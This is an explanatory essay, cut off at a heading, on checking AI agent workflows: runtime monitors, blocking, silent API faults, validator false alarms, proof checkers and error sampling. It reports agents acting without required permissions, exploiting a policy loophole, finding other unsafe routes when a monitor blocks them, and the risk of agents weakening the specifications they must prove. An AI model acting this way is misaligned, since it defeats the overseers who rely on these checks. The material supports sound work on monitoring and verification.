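Rawls uses a legal hearing as an example of an imperfect procedure, but his classification leaves out whether the hearing treats the defendant fairly. Suppose a court convicts a guilty defendant without letting her speak. The verdict is correct by the separate standard because it matches the facts. Many people would still say the court wronged her, because she had a right to answer the charge. That right does not depend on whether her answer would have changed the verdict.

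### Grading outcomes or grading processes

Developers who test agents disagree about how much an agent's process should count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, though a common instinct, makes tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. The article concludes that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, but still recommends checking that the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

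Anthropic's example is a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written but, according to Anthropic, gave the customer a better solution. The airline, however, might regard the loophole as a mistake in its policy and the booking as a loss.

Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks part of the process by requiring calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. The sample doesn't specify the order of these calls, so a grader that followed it literally would pass an agent that issued the refund first and verified identity afterwards, too late to prevent a refund to the wrong person.

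The strongest practical reason to examine the process is that a workflow that succeeded by luck may fail on the next case. Suppose one refund request in 200 comes from an impostor. A workflow that never checks identity pays the right person in the other 199. A test on 100 random requests has a 61% chance of containing no impostor, and a grader that looked only at outcomes would then find nothing wrong. A grader that read the traces would notice the missing check in the first run.

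Vasudevan and colleagues found that such omissions tend to recur across runs. In 68% of cases where a model acted without a required permission at least once, it did so in at least two of its three runs. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the omissions were not generally shortcuts.

An agent can also succeed because it came across the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this by placing either the correct answer or a matched wrong one where an agent could find it. In their main comparison, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher when the planted answer was correct, so many of the successes depended on it. A refund agent that copied its decisions from old notes on customers' files would have the same weakness, because a new customer has no notes.

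However, some measures of luck are too broad. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies up to 23.2% of a coding model's successes as "Lucky Passes", but it bases this partly on the length of a run and wasted steps, and a slow run may reach a correct program without luck.

Some evidence suggests that learning to follow a procedure improves results. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that after training on procedures, a model became more compliant and more accurate on tasks held out from training. The same study found large models giving correct answers from memory when they should have used a tool, but such answers become wrong when the facts change.

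People's rights are a separate reason to require a process, even if every outcome were right. *CXBench* includes a case in which a bank customer phones to report an error in an electronic payment. If the bank requires written confirmation, the US rule Regulation E obliges it to tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. An agent could file the dispute correctly without telling her this. The bank's record would look complete, but the customer would not know that she had to confirm the error in writing.

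The two sides could agree on many cases by defining the outcome more broadly, for example by counting "the customer has received the notice" as part of the required result. This does not work for steps whose value depends on their timing, such as a patient's consent to sharing his records. If an agent asks for consent after sharing them, the patient had no chance to refuse beforehand.

It seems best, then, to leave the route open except for steps that protect someone or prevent an error the final result would not reveal. BABA-Bench does roughly this by accepting any route on which the agent has the permission and evidence it needs when it acts. The list of mandatory steps should be short, because each one can be wrong in the way Salas's completeness rule was, but it must include steps that are easy to lose in a larger system. *EAIR* (2026) studied a simulated company in which one workflow,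 in 62.1% of episodes, bypassed its only reviewer with access to the policy, and a score for the final decision did not reflect this.

A fixed workflow can enforce many of these steps more easily than it can ensure a correct judgement. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 a route already known to be safe, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark. The shop could go further and put the identity check in ordinary code just before step 5, so that the model could not skip it. The model could still misread the clearance policy, but the money would at least go to the person who placed the order.

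## Checking a workflow while it runs

An identity check just before the payment step is a simple case of runtime verification, which means testing a run against a stated property while it is in progress. Leucker, in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, recommends using it to check the assumptions about the environment that earlier proofs rely on. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, extends the idea to language models. Nobody can verify a model's internal reasoning, so the check covers only what the model does.

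### From events to a response

Suppose the shop now requires a clerk to approve each refund before step 5 pays it. Runtime verification of this rule works as follows:

1. The workflow's software reports each relevant event, such as a clerk's approval or a request to pay.
2. The shop states a property that every run must satisfy. Here, it is that no payment happens before approval.
3. A small program called a monitor updates its record after each event and decides whether the run still satisfies the property. In the simplest case, as Leucker describes, its output is just yes or no.
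4. If an event would break the property, the software responds. It can warn, block the payment, retry an earlier step or escalate the case to a person.

Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express the property exactly:

G (pay → O approve)

G means "at every point in the run", O means "now or at some earlier point", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula requires that whenever the workflow pays, a clerk has already approved. A monitor that tracks one order needs to store only whether a clerk has approved it.

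This property is too weak if the case can change. A clerk might approve a refund of $65, after which someone edits the amount to $265. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, discusses the same problem in software development, where someone changes a program after it has passed its tests. The operator S, for "since", gives a stronger rule:

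G (pay → (¬change S approve))

This requires an approval with no change since (¬ means "not"). The monitor still doesn't need to search the history. After each event, the approval counts as valid if the event is an approval, or if the approval was already valid and the event is not a change.

| Event | Is the approval valid afterwards? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves $65 | Yes | None |
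| Amount changes to $265 | No | None |
| Workflow requests payment | No | Block and ask the clerk |
| Clerk approves $265 | Yes | None |
| Workflow requests payment | Yes | Allow |

Bollig proved in Lean that a monitor using this update rule always agrees with the formula, even when several agents exchange messages. In a code-review example, the monitor took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event.

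Some properties cannot be decided until the run ends. For example, the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" cannot be violated halfway through, because the confirmation may still come. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitoring system that keeps such obligations pending, reminds the agent of them at the end of the session, and records a failure if they remain unmet.

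Other properties concern several runs, such as a rule that the shop must treat identical cases alike. Francalanza points out that one trace may not hold enough information to decide them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that expressing a cap on the rate of false positives over a period requires a language that can count, which basic temporal logic cannot do.

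### What blocking can achieve

A monitor can issue a warning at any time, but it can prevent a payment only if the software holds the payment until the monitor decides. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out what prevention requires. Every payment must pass through a point where the software can hold it, and no other payment may go through between the check and the release. The monitor must reject every request that would violate the property being checked, and a rejection or a monitor failure must stop the payment. A second payment route without a monitor would break the guarantee, as would a setting that lets payments through when the monitor times out.

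Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. If the property is that nobody ever requests an unapproved payment, a single such request breaks it permanently, even if the request is blocked. A monitor that blocks whenever its property is broken would then reject later payments that a clerk had approved. It usually makes more sense to check whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far.

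Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks from the benchmark SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks involved a request the company's procedure permits, and others involved one it forbids.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
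| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model stopped most forbidden actions but also many permitted ones. With a weaker agent, the prompt's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. But ContrAgent had an advantage because SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that converts easily into rules. Few companies have their policies in that form.

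Blocking can work much less well when the agent has to find another way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a test in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a single study. The finding may differ from the SOPBench result because a SOPBench agent given a forbidden request only has to stop.

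The response to a violation also matters. *AgentLTL* tested two responses on seven models. The milder one blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five models. The stricter one ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It produced the lowest compliance of any setting for three models, which lost the chance to recover. Ending a run can also do harm if, for example, the refund workflow stops after payment and the customer is never notified.

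### Necessary and sufficient checks

A monitor can detect that an approval occurred, but not whether the case deserved it. A clerk who clicks "approve" without opening the order produces the same event as one who reads the policy carefully. If the shop treated the model's "yes" in step 3 as the approval, the jacket run would satisfy the property. Ferrando's rule requires evidence of approval to come from a trusted source and concern the right case, and a model's statement that something is approved does not count.

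In one of Ferrando's tests, when the monitor ignored which incident an approval belonged to, it treated an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. When it received events from only one of two connected systems, it missed the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

A necessary check is one that every correct result passes, so failing it proves an error, but passing it does not prove that the result is correct. A sufficient check is one that only correct results pass, so passing it proves that the result is correct relative to the specification. The refund workflow could use both kinds.

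| Check | Does every correct result pass? | Do only correct results pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes or no and names a clause in the policy | Yes | No, the jacket decision passes |
| The refund is at most the price plus delivery | Yes | No, the $65 passes |
| A "yes" is for a non-clearance item returned within 30 days | No, a clearance jacket sent in the wrong size fails | Yes |
| The amount equals what code recalculates from the answer and its ground | Yes | Yes, for step 4 alone |

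The last two checks also depend on an accurate order record. The shop could block any refund that fails a necessary check, pay automatically when the third check passes, and send the remaining approvals, including the one for the jacket, to a clerk. Sending these cases to a clerk is a form of abstention, which means withholding an answer or passing the case to a person instead of giving an unverified result.

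Following rules about the order of steps is seldom enough to ensure a correct answer. *AgentLTL* scored models on how well they followed a procedure in artificial arithmetic tasks. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 out of 1 for compliance but gave the right answer only 43% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower on compliance, at 0.74, but was right 94% of the time.

A workflow can also satisfy a rule by doing nothing. For example, a workflow that never makes a payment satisfies "no payment before approval". *AgentLTL* has the same problem with a rule that everything named in an answer must appear in the tools' output. A refusal to answer satisfies this rule because it names nothing.

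### SilentGuard and silent API faults

Necessary checks can also protect a workflow from wrong data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies faults in APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. For example, an agent might ask an API how many clearance jackets are medium, but use the wrong name for the size filter because the documentation is wrong. Some APIs would reject the request. Others would ignore the unknown filter, count all clearance jackets and return that number with status code 200, which signals success, so nothing in the response would reveal the fault.

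Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too large. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these silent faults. The researchers made the mistakes deliberately, so the study does not measure how often agents make them.

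Their system, SilentGuard, tests counts with an identity. If N is the number of records that match a condition, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the shop has 120 clearance jackets, of which 30 are medium, 12 are "medium long" and 78 are other sizes. The agent requests the number of medium jackets.

| What the API does | Medium | Not medium | Sum | All clearance jackets | Does the identity hold? |
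|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the size filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | No |
| Matches any size that starts with "medium" | 42 | 78 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | No |

In the second row, the identity fails, which reveals the ignored filter. In the third, the count of 42 passes the check but is wrong, so passing doesn't prove that a count is correct. In the last row, the check fails even though 30 is right, so a failure proves only that the API mishandled one of the queries, which may not be the one the agent asked.

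The harness, which is the code that runs the agent's tool calls, sends the extra queries itself. If the identity fails, the harness repeats the request once. If it fails again, the harness removes the count from the response before the agent receives it. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. SilentGuard also has less certain checks, learned from past responses. If one of those fails, the harness only warns the agent.

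The main test had 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. Dip and colleagues introduced six types of fault into the API, one at a time, and left each one in place for the whole run. The table shows averages for seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Method | Wrong, with faults | Correct, with faults | Correct, without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
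| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | – | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The experiments separate three things that a guard might provide: evidence of the fault, permission to abstain, and enforcement. Enforcement without evidence achieved almost nothing. When the harness blocked every count that an LLM judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong if the judge did not have the results of the extra queries, compared with 6.1% if it did. A wrong count looks like any other number, so the judge needed other counts to compare it with.

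Evidence alone also had little effect. When the better-informed judge only gave advice, the agents still reported the count it had flagged in 77.4% of flagged runs. The agents reacted to warnings but still gave a number. In one part of the study, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Letting agents answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference once they also had evidence, but the effect varied greatly between models, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. Under SilentGuard, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers. SilentGuard combines all three elements, because its message withholding a count also includes permission to abstain. Its low error rate is also partly by design, since the harness releases only counts that have passed the check.

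More capable models also reported wrong counts. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which newer ones have since overtaken, were wrong in 59.0–89.4% of faulty runs without a guard and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. A warning alone reduced the strongest model's error rate to 11.3%, but the other two were still wrong more than half the time. The strongest model's result suggests that future models may need less enforcement.

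SilentGuard avoids errors mainly by not answering. Correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and some of the correct answers it withheld may have been useful. It did less well on six new fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the system. When they tested the harness on these without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining errors came from faults that preserve the identity, like the "medium long" example.

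Dip and colleagues also tried a version that repaired a failed count by calculating it another way instead of withholding it. On the new fault types, this version returned 79 correct answers, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but also 102 wrong ones, compared with 53. It marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified.

Sending every request twice worked better than SilentGuard when a fault soon cleared, but left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault persisted. On another benchmark, resending also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. Retrying is therefore much safer for steps that only read data.

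A simpler check did just as well on real APIs. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Unguarded agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% under SilentGuard and 21.0% with only a check of the filter name against the API's published list of valid names. This check also helped agents find the right answer, because the error message often listed the correct name. If an API's owner makes it reject unknown filters, its users won't need an identity to detect them.

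### Coverage and risk

A system that may abstain needs two measures. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Either measure alone can mislead. A workflow that answers only one easy case in a thousand could have no risk but would be almost useless.

Dip and colleagues combined their results to estimate both measures for a mix of tasks in which 25% have a fault.

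| Method | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% |
| LLM judge that only advises | 91% | 24.0% |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

Out of 1,000 such tasks, an unguarded agent would give about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, it would give about 650 right and 20 wrong, and leave about 230 more tasks for someone else to handle. Automatic repair looks attractive here because these figures cover only the faults it was designed for.

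If people resolve the extra 230 tasks correctly, SilentGuard saves money when a wrong answer costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a person's review. A wrong answer would cost more than that for most payments, but may not for a casual question about stock levels. The assumed fault rate of 25% is probably much higher than in most workflows. With fewer faults, SilentGuard would prevent fewer errors, but it would also withhold fewer counts, since in these tests it did not reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks.

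A shop can decide case by case whether a clerk should review a refund that the model has approved. Suppose a review costs the shop $4, a wrong refund costs it $65, and the clerk is always right. The shop should then send an approval to the clerk whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 4/65, or about 6%. This rule requires a reliable estimate of that chance, and the model's stated confidence may not be one.

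Abstention can also cause harm that the risk figure leaves out. If a customer is entitled to money and her case waits three days for a clerk, the delay harms her even though she hasn't received a wrong answer. The second model in the SOPBench test turned away legitimate customers, which a company would miss if it measured only how many forbidden requests it blocked.

### When the validator is wrong

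All of these checks need a correct specification and correct code, and a mistake in either can stop good work. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of this. Maat is a commercial system that checks the data one agent hands to the next against a written contract. The checks contain no language model, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict under the same rules and settings.

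Elina tested Maat in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and Elina deliberately introduced defects into their data. Some of Maat's catches were valuable. In one insurance case, an agent passed on a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed €810, and Maat stopped the run before the payment step.

The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved results in all six workflows. Elina later found that the scoring for three of them had given full marks to any early halt, whether or not it was justified. Elina then reviewed all 94 halts by hand. Forty-five had stopped a planted defect, 13 had stopped a defect that nobody had planted, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work.

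Faults in the validators caused all 35:

- In 22 cases, a safety mechanism carried over its state from earlier trials and switched Maat to its strictest checks. These required a record of where data came from, but looked for it in only one place and missed records that agents had put elsewhere.
- In eight cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing data.
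- In four cases, an agent correctly denied an insurance claim and set the payout to €0, but Maat compared this with the amount due on a valid claim.
- In one case, Maat read the number of transactions in each country as a tax rate.

When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, the workflows with Maat scored lower than those without it in four of the six domains. Much of the apparent saving in model costs for hospital triage and business sales came from stopping correct work early. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported new live trials. Elina's company built Maat and keeps parts of it secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

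Because Maat is deterministic, one mistake about €0 payouts could block every correct denial until somebody noticed.

False alarms can make up an even larger share of halts in ordinary use, where defects are rarer than in tests with planted defects. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of wrong refunds and mistakenly stops 2% of correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, it stops nine of those and about 20 correct ones. About two thirds of its alarms are false, and clerks may start to dismiss alarms without checking the refunds.

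The absence of an alert does not mean that a monitor has confirmed the result. Elina lists several reasons besides a correct result why a monitor might raise no alert. The relevant defect may never have arisen, an earlier halt may have ended the run first, or the monitor may be faulty because its rule reads the wrong field.

Using a language model to write the rules can introduce further mistakes. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8–34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. ContrAgent can also use a model to draft its rules, but it translates each formula back into plain language so a person can review it.

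Elina recommends first running new rules in a mode that records problems without stopping anything. The shop could do this with its refund rules for a few weeks and have a clerk read every alarm. It should also test the monitor on cases with known answers. For example, the monitor should flag a payment that nobody approved and let through a correctly refused refund of $0.

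## Tasks where a checker can confirm the result

A count that passes SilentGuard's check can still be wrong. For some other tasks a sufficient check exists, so code can confirm that a result is right. These tasks are the main exception to the rule that correct execution doesn't guarantee a correct outcome. The argument has two premises:

1. The checker accepts a result only if the result meets the specification.
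2. The workflow releases a result only if the checker has accepted it.

Every released result therefore meets the specification. Neither premise concerns the model, so the conclusion holds even if the model guesses. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that, for models that produce proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

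The disadvantage is that the workflow may release nothing. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, all of 20 attempts will fail about 12% of the time.

Still, a checker makes repeated attempts far more useful. A company could run each attempt on a copy of its records and keep the first that passed the check. This would suit a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which completed most of Li and colleagues' business tasks at least once but few on every attempt.

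Suppose a workflow has to write 8,633 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The model proposes 83 × 104. Code multiplies the numbers, gets 8,632 and rejects the answer. The model then proposes 89 × 97. This time the code gets 8,633, so the workflow releases the answer. The same check takes only one multiplication for a very large number, even though its factors can be extremely hard to find.

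The checker must require factors greater than 1, because 1 × 8,633 would otherwise pass. If the number were 8,641, which is prime, no answer could pass. The workflow would eventually stop without an answer, but that would not prove the number is prime.

### Certifying algorithms

Programmers used this approach long before language models. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, which is extra data proving that the answer is correct for that input. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes the checker as a program that takes the input, answer and witness and accepts them only if the witness proves the answer correct.

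The paper's example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12, and the witness is the pair of integers 3 and −4, because 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. The checker confirms two facts:

- 12 divides both 84 and 60, so it is a common divisor.
- 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 equals 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide this result, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

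If a faulty program answered 6, the answer would pass the division test, but the program could not supply a witness, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 60 always gives a multiple of 12.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers adopted this approach around 1995 and rewrote all its algorithms to produce witnesses. A wrong answer could then go unnoticed only if the checker also failed. The developers considered the checkers simple enough to be evidently correct. The 2013 paper gives a method for proving that a checker is correct.

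A witness can also show that a task has no solution. Suppose the invented shop asks a model for a staff timetable, and the model returns the answer that none is possible because three Saturday shifts overlap, each needs its own first-aider, and the shop employs only two. Code can confirm this by counting the overlapping shifts and the first-aiders. Without such a witness, the shop could not tell whether no timetable existed or the model had failed to find one.

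### Proof checkers

Some specifications need a full proof as their witness. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a formal statement and a proof of it. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Most of Lean's code can therefore contain bugs without letting an invalid proof through. According to *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), one remaining risk is that a bug in the translation could lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

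The proofs can be far too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions and axioms behind it to know what the proof establishes. The theorem fits on one line and states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2.

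Statements about software are usually much longer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines. Reading them takes far less work than reading the proofs, but a mistake in them could make the proofs misleading.

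Chaudhuri and colleagues separated writing specifications from writing proofs. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. If the agents writing the proofs had also been able to change the specification, they could have made a proof easier by weakening what it had to show.

### Security proofs for 123 libraries

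Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

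Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of these tests into formal statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement covers one test program, which must exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

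No amount of testing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, so they can miss errors for a long time. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs in these libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, cites hundreds of bugs and about 180 million lines of proofs.

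Releasing only what a checker accepts also limited what the project could publish. Claude did not manage to produce proofs for some test programs, so Anthropic could publish only the specifications for those programs.

Besides being limited by input size, the guarantee covers only single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard library.

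Leip's team has a proof for a program on the more common x86 processors, but the proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main code begins.

A program can also meet the no-crash requirement and still do the wrong thing, such as a refund calculator that always returns $1,000 and exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

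### Proofs of the wrong statement

A checker guarantees only that a result meets the specification, so the guarantee is worth little if the specification is not what people want. Even specialists can get a formal statement wrong. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced that it and a partner had verified 62 processor instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton reports that only 51 of the 62 had complete and correct proofs. Some of the others were unfinished or missing, but three problems concerned the statements themselves:

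- Because of a copy-and-paste error, the theorem about one comparison instruction applied only when a certain value was both 0 and 1. That never happens, so the theorem was true whatever the instruction did.
- The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes compared them with the specification for loading one byte. These proofs were also unfinished.
- The theorem for a jump instruction left out inputs on which the standard requires an extra step. SP1 did not perform that step, so it failed on those inputs.

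The theorem about the comparison instruction covered no cases, which made it true, so Lean's kernel was correct to accept it. That instruction turned out to work, but an ordinary test suite exposed a fault in the jump instruction. Few real programs would have triggered the fault, and Succinct has since fixed it. An audit assisted by a language model listed each theorem's goal and assumptions and found the other two problems. A simpler safeguard against empty theorems is to require an example that satisfies all the assumptions.

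Errors of this sort may become more common if models write the statements as well as the proofs. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make each one wrong. Eight models then translated both versions of each step into Lean. In one altered step, the assumption was 3ˣ = 5 and the conclusion was 3ˣ⁺² = 51, but the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model trained for such translation, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem.

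All four specially trained models often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, generally did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less often.

The same problem appeared when experts reviewed *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students check their proofs. They found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), where students most needed a check, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%).

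Models can also replace an unusual specification with a familiar one, as they did with the business processes in the study by Kourani and colleagues. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to formally specify how the program Etcd implements a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification in the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

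Testing can help find such mismatches. OpenNET reports that in another part of the 123-library project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it followed a formal description of the language. The interpreter's results matched those of the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known special cases. This is good evidence that the description is accurate, but the test covered only a sample of possible programs.

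A statement can also be accurate but cover less than a reader expects. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem, but it would not compress anything.

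In more than 105 million test runs, kirancodes found no memory errors in the verified code. The tests found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, which nobody had written any theorems about. The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The proofs were still valid despite the runtime bug, but they could not protect users from it.

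### Tasks that code can only partly check

Many workflow outputs have no complete formal standard. *SoK* examined this for fact-checking, where professionals follow a nine-stage routine. Automated systems match new claims to earlier ones and write justifications for their verdicts, but neither task has a stated criterion for a correct result. None of the 121 works the survey classified formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict.

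*SoK* recommends that a system produce a "warrant" with each verdict. The warrant is a separate statement of what the system guarantees and on what grounds, and others can check it. An office workflow could do the same for part of a judgement by requiring the model to support its answer with specific evidence and using code to check what it can.

Suppose a customer sends the shop a long complaint about a $60 jacket, and a model summarises it as "The zip sticks and she wants $60 back." The shop could require an exact quotation from the complaint for each claim. Code could then catch an invented quotation or a wrong amount by checking the quotations and figures against the complaint. But if the complaint also said that the zip cut her son's hand, the summary would still pass, even though it left out the most important fact.

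Code also can't confirm that a quotation supports the claim attached to it. In the jacket run, the model could have quoted the policy's exception for wrong sizes and the words "too small" from the customer's email. Both quotations would have been genuine, but the decision would still have been wrong.

Splitting a task this way is still worthwhile. If 40 of every 100 wrong summaries contained an invented quotation or a wrong figure, code could stop those 40 with little effort. A clerk reviewing the rest could concentrate on omissions and misreadings.

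The shop could also make more of the judgement checkable by changing its rules. For example, its policy could define a faulty zip as one that fails to close in three attempts on video. Anyone could then apply the rule the same way, and a model would have less to decide. But a customer whose zip closed on the third attempt and broke a week later would get no refund, even if the shop meant the policy to cover such cases.

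## Measuring errors in live use: sampling and human review

No program can confirm some of the shop's decisions and summaries, even after code has checked what it can. A clerk can judge them by reading the email and the policy, but the shop built the workflow so that clerks wouldn't have to do this for every case. The usual compromise is for people to check a random sample. The shop can then estimate how many of the unchecked results are wrong, though not which ones.

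### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose a clerk checks n randomly chosen refund decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

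| Checks without an error | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The same formula gives the sample size needed to find an error. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the clerk needs to check 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. With 100 checks, her chance is 63%.

If a sample of 300 has no errors, the shop can reasonably rule out an error rate above 1%, because a higher rate would rarely produce a clean sample. The true rate could be zero or 0.9%, and at 0.9% a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month would still get about 90 of them wrong.

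The bound also holds only if the clerk recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles, and 300 checks with no errors found rule out only error rates above 2%.

A random sample may also contain too few rare cases to measure how well the model handles them. If 2% of refund requests concern clearance items, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six decisions are correct, the shop can rule out only error rates above 39%, so the model could still be misreading the clearance policy a third of the time. The shop would do better to draw a separate sample of clearance cases. It should also start counting again whenever it changes the model or the instruction, because the earlier checks tested a different version of the step.

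### Correcting the count of an imperfect checker

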